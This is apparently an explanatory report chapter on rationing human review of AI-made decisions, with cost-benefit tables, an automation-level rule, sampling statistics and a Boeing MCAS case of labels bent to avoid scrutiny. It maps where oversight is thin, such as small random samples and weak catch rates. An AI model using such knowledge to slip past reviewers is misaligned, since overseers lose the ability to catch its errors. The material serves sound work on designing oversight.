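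In court, error-catching may not be measurable. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is through another legal procedure, so there is no independent set of correct answers from which to calculate a judge's catch rate. A human judge can therefore be worth keeping without any estimate of d.

The three reasons call for different arrangements. To catch errors, an organisation needs a checker that makes mistakes on different cases from the AI. It can review only a sample of decisions, keep the reviewer anonymous, or use a machine if that works better. Accountability requires a named person for every decision who has enough time and authority to refuse, though that person may use AI. Legitimacy depends on who has the right to decide and on what the people affected will accept, so it can require unaided human judgment even where AI would make fewer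 mistakes.

Accuracy still matters when there are other reasons for a person to decide, because the extra errors often harm someone else. Laux and Ruschemeier read the AI Act's focus on automation bias as putting human autonomy ahead of accuracy, and point out that wrongly overruling an AI can also violate people's rights. A patient gains little from having an accountable doctor if that doctor misses a tumour that the software found. In such cases, a doctor who uses the software can be just as accountable, so accountability rarely justifies hiding the AI's output. Legitimacy sometimes justifies hiding it, but the organisation should then admit that it is accepting more errors for this reason.

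The safety officer's company could have her use the tool and answer for everything she accepts, while her colleague reads selected reports unassisted to catch what she and the tool missed. The manager who chose the tool and set the number of reports per week should answer for those choices, so that the officer isn't blamed for a workload that left her no time to read.

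## A worked allocation of limited review hours

The safety officer's colleague has limited hours, so the company must choose which decisions to give him. It must first settle which decisions a machine may make without any person. Mohamed Chahine Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which covers software security, gives the most detailed published rule for this. The rule uses the five properties of an action listed near the start to set a maximum level of automation.

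### Who may decide

Ghanem defines three of the properties more narrowly than their names suggest. Time-criticality depends on how the time available compares with the time a competent person would need for a review. A second AI model counts as an independent test for verifiability only if measurements show that its misses are nearly unrelated to the first model's errors. Adversarial exposure is high if an attacker could influence the inputs, or if the action changes training data, model weights or the checks themselves.

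| Most automation allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts alone | Easy to undo, minor consequences, verifiable, little adversarial exposure | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| Machine acts within preset limits, people audit a sample | Easy to undo or verifiable, and too urgent for review; or just one of the conditions above fails | Blocking a suspicious source for a limited time |
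| Person approves each action, judging before seeing the machine's recommendation | Severe or hard to undo, with time for review | Merging code that controls logins |
| Machine advises, person decides | Hard to verify, and either severe or exposed to an adversary | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |
| People only | Changes to a specification or to the preset limits, acceptance of remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, closing an incident | Replacing the model that reviews code |

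The last row reserves decisions for people, but AI may still draft a new specification. Only the middle row specifies when the person should see the AI's output, and no row calls for unassisted review.

The rows also overlap. Publishing a model's weights fits the third row because it is severe and impossible to undo, the fourth because it is hard to verify, and the last because someone has to accept the remaining risk. The cautious approach is to apply the strictest row that fits.

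Nobody has tested the rule, and it does little to help ration review hours. An evaluation report and a 300-page safety argument can both fall in the fourth row, even though an unassisted reviewer may be useful on the report and nearly useless on the safety argument.

### Dividing 150 hours

Suppose the company can afford 150 hours of unassisted review a month, at $150 an hour. It could use those hours to review five kinds of decision, all of which have already passed assisted review. The evaluations are reports in which a model related to the one under test did the grading. The long arguments are technical documents of several hundred pages. The figures are illustrative. As before, p is the chance of an error, d the catch rate, L the loss a catch avoids, f the false-alarm rate and D the cost of a false alarm.

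| Decision | Number a month | p | d | L | f | D | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of model weights | 1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | $20 million | 0.2 | $200,000 | 80 |
| Permanent data deletion | 10 | 0.04 | 0.6 | $100,000 | 0.05 | $1,000 | 2 |
| Evaluation graded by a related model | 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | $1 million | 0.15 | $20,000 | 20 |
| Very long technical argument | 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | $500,000 | 0.3 | $20,000 | 40 |
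| Account suspension | 400 | 0.03 | 0.5 | $2,000 | 0.05 | $100 | 0.5 |

Reviewing everything would take 580 hours. The cost-benefit test from the section on theory gives the value of each review. For the release, the reviewer's catches are worth $300,000 on average (0.05 × 0.3 × $20 million). After subtracting $38,000 for his false alarms and $12,000 for his time, the review is worth $250,000, or $3,125 for each of the 80 hours it takes.

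| Decision | Value of one review | Value per hour | Break-even d | Hours allocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of model weights | $250,000 | $3,125 | 0.05 | 80 |
| Permanent data deletion | $2,052 | $1,026 | 0.09 | 20 (all ten) |
| Evaluation graded by a related model | $19,300 | $965 | 0.06 | 40 (two of four) |
| Very long technical argument | −$10,400 | −$260 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Account suspension | −$50 | −$100 | Above 1 | 10 (random samples) |

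The company assigns review hours in order of value per hour, starting with the highest. It reviews the release, all ten deletions and two of the evaluations, which it picks at random so that nobody can predict which ones will be reviewed. These 140 hours of review are worth about $309,000 a month. The company spends the other ten hours on random samples of the suspensions.

Working down a ranked list can waste hours when reviews come in large blocks. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank AI answers for checking by a similar ratio, but they point out that finding the best mix is a knapsack problem, like choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of fixed size. Here the best use of all 150 hours would be the release, three evaluations and only five deletions. That mix is worth about $9,000 a month more, so the samples cost the company that much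 in forgone reviews.

The hours should also go to more than one person, since 150 hours is roughly a full working month. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that sending routine actions to a reviewer who tires uses up attention he needs for dangerous ones, though it shows this only in a model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in each risk tier and watching for signs of overload, such as a lengthening queue.

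### Why the largest loss is a poor guide

Many companies would first review the decisions where they have the most to lose. With 150 hours this does no harm, because the hours run out before reaching the long arguments. With 380 hours, ranking by L would cover everything except the suspensions. It would put 200 hours into the long arguments, at an expected loss of $52,000. The 380 hours together would then be worth about $296,000, less than the company got from 140 well-chosen hours.

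Ranking by expected loss, p × L, doesn't fix this, because it puts the five kinds of decision in the same order. Reviewing the long arguments is a poor use of hours because their d is 0.02, which means the reviewer catches one flawed argument in fifty. That number is made up, but low catch rates on complex technical material are plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault.

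Park and colleagues tested the general point on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Only 144 could be checked. One ranking used only the estimated chance that an answer was wrong, and the other also used how severe and how fixable the error was likely to be. The two selections contained nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence could correct about 43 of the errors in the first and about 102 in the second.

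No human reviewer took part in that test, and the researchers set the fixability scores themselves. The second ranking also left more of the severe errors unchecked. In one breakdown, it selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, because such errors are hard to correct. The company has the same problem with its long arguments. Dropping a useless review saves money, but one in ten of those arguments is still wrong.

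### How far the estimates can be off

The release review has a wide margin, since d could fall from 0.3 to 0.05 before the review cost more than it saved. The same hours could cover the other two evaluations instead, so the release review is the better use of them as long as d is above about 0.09. However, errors in several estimates multiply. The review would still be worth its cost if p were 0.02 or if d were 0.1, but if both were true it would lose about $11,000.

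The order of the deletions and the evaluations is much less certain. The evaluations would come first if their d were 0.27 instead of 0.25. The $100,000 loss from a wrong deletion may also be too high. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) suggests that a coding agent's failure plausibly costs a business tens of thousands of dollars in recovery and downtime. Reviewing a deletion is worthwhile if the loss is at least $14,500, so with a corrected figure the deletions would probably still merit review but rank below the evaluations.

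Assumptions about reviewers can matter more than anything about the AI. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases business AI systems must send to people to reach a given reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to people. The officer's company should therefore measure d before spending much effort refining L.

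For account suspensions, a half-hour review isn't worth doing whatever the value of d, because it costs $75 and even a perfect reviewer would save only $60 on average. A ten-minute review would break even if d stayed at 0.5, but d would probably fall with less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average.

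A better option is to review only the suspensions that could do the most damage. At the same error and catch rates, a half-hour review is worth its cost when a wrongful suspension would cost more than about $5,300. The system in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) works roughly this way. It acts on most accounts automatically but keeps a human reviewer for some managed accounts, where a false accusation would hurt a real business most.

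### What the random samples can reveal

Ten hours are enough to review 20 suspensions, and the colleague will often find nothing wrong with any of them. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the highest error rate that remains plausible after n cases without an error:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence.

After 20 clean cases, an error rate of up to about 14% is still possible. After 300, the limit falls to about 1%, but reaching 300 at 20 cases a month takes 15 months, during which the tool or the customers will probably change. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* approximates the limit as 3 divided by the number of cases. It also warns that finding no events means little unless the search for them was thorough. The colleague misses half of the wrongful suspensions, so the true limits are nearer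 28% and 2%.

The company needs fewer than 300 cases because it only has to know whether it is right to skip full review. With these costs, reviewing every suspension would be worthwhile if more than about 8% of them were wrong. The colleague would see half of those errors, which is 4% of suspensions. Carter and Woolson's formula can also give the sample size needed to rule out a given error rate. For a visible error rate of 4%, that is 74 cases with no visible errors. Reviewing them would take a little under four months.

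With samples this small, the company may take months to notice that the tool has got worse. If the share of wrongful suspensions tripled from 3% to 9%, a month's sample would still show no errors about 40% of the time. Over four months, the chance of seeing none falls to about 3%. A good average can also hide poor performance for one language or type of customer, so some of the 20 cases should come from the groups the company knows least about. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) develops this idea into an algorithm that allocates a fixed budget of human checks, learning from the results which tasks need them most.

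Ghanem predicts that when there are many decisions, auditing a sample catches more errors than having a person approve each one, because people stop checking carefully. He would count the prediction as wrong if approvers kept catching the same share of errors as the volume rose. Sampling also gives reviewers some of the unaided practice they need, which is one reason *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a share of decisions for people.

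### When unassisted review is too weak

The company still has to deal with the five long arguments. Judgment-first review is the smallest change, because the officer has to study each argument anyway and can write down her view before opening the tool's. It won't help much if she can't follow 300 pages any better than her colleague can. It may work better on one or two narrow questions.

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) examined where human judgment is most useful in peer review. It divided the assessment of 3,408 machine-learning papers into ten aspects and combined AI scores on all ten with human judgments on a few. Adding human judgments on three aspects (whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the work was and how much it mattered) predicted a paper's average score about as well as adding them on all ten. Choosing the aspects on which people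 and the AI seemed most likely to disagree worked much less well. The AI could not replace the reviewers, since one model recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected.

Tan and colleagues used another AI model to extract the human judgments from old reviews, and their target was the reviewers' own average score, which could be wrong. They also don't claim to save time, since a reviewer still has to read the paper. If the colleague could judge the evidence in ten hours instead of 40, with as many false alarms as before, he would still need a d of about 0.14. Tan and colleagues' method never selected ethics, because few reviews mentioned it, so they recommend that people always assess ethics, safety and similar matters regardless of the statistics.

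The person doing the narrower review needs to know that the case was difficult for the tool, but not the tool's answer. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better when they were told that an AI had passed them a case but didn't see its prediction.

A different tool costs less than a person but must raise few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3, false alarms alone cost $5,400 per argument, so even a free tool would have to catch about 11% of the flawed arguments to break even. A program that reruns the argument's calculations should raise far fewer false alarms than a second language model that comments on everything. But it won't catch a false assumption, because the calculations that follow from one can be correct.

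A reversible trial reduces L instead of raising d. The company could move data to locked storage for 30 days before deleting it. If restoring the data cost $5,000, reviewing each deletion would no longer be worth the time, and the 20 hours saved would cover a third evaluation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies the same logic to cutting a live computer off from the network. It allows a machine to do this without approval only if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. Offering a model through the company's own servers before publishing its weights is also a kind of trial, but it can't show what outsiders would do once they could modify the model.

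Finally, the company can investigate before it decides. Here, D is the combined cost of the investigation and the resulting delay. If a $20,000 investigation always settled whether a long argument was sound, investigating would be worth $32,000 per argument, whereas the unassisted review loses $10,400. Investigating every argument would pay even if it found only 36% of the flawed ones.

The same reasoning applies to the weight release, where it is a serious objection to the allocation above. Investigating every release would be worth $810,000 if the investigation always found the error, compared with $250,000 for the 80-hour review. Investigation is the better choice if it would find more than about 44% of the errors. The company doesn't have enough investigators to investigate everything, because the first four kinds of decision would need 20 investigations a month, while the funded reviews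 lead to only about 1.2. But there is only one release a month, so the company could probably investigate each one and spend the colleague's 80 hours elsewhere.

### Labels that people have reasons to bend

The allocation depends on estimates, and the people who know most about a decision often want it to go through quickly. A team that wanted to avoid the 80-hour review could estimate the loss from a bad release at $3 million instead of $20 million, which is just low enough for the review to fail the test. It could also call the release "limited research access", or split one large deletion into ten that are each too small for anyone to check.

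Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a label that reduced scrutiny. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. In 2013, Boeing employees described MCAS as an addition to an existing system and so avoided certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Congressional investigators found an email warning that presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Nobody corrected the misleading label when Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and let a single sensor trigger it. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reported that an international review concluded Boeing had not fully told the FAA about this change.

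Banks sort their financial models into tiers and have similar incentives. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects someone independent to reassess each model's tier and the information used to assign it. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* also call for periodic reviews of the tiering method itself. The officer's company could adopt both practices. Someone outside the release team should set p and L, and the company should use a few of the random samples to check whether low-tier decisions belong in that tier. A cluster of estimates just below the threshold for review would be a warning sign.

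The company should also reconsider tiers on fixed dates and whenever the facts behind them change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly requires departments that automate decisions to update a system's impact assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. A new AI tool should prompt the officer's company to reconsider tiers, because it can change both p and d. So should a new use for an old decision, such as making a recently evaluated model the officer's next review tool.

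Sample results can also trigger a new estimate of p, but one confirmed error in a month's 20 suspensions is weak evidence. Even if the error rate were still 3%, the colleague would find at least one error in about a quarter of the monthly samples. He would find two or more in only one month in 28, so two is a reasonable threshold. The company should also keep a running total of confirmed errors, because even if the error rate tripled, he would find two or more in the same sample in fewer than one month in four.
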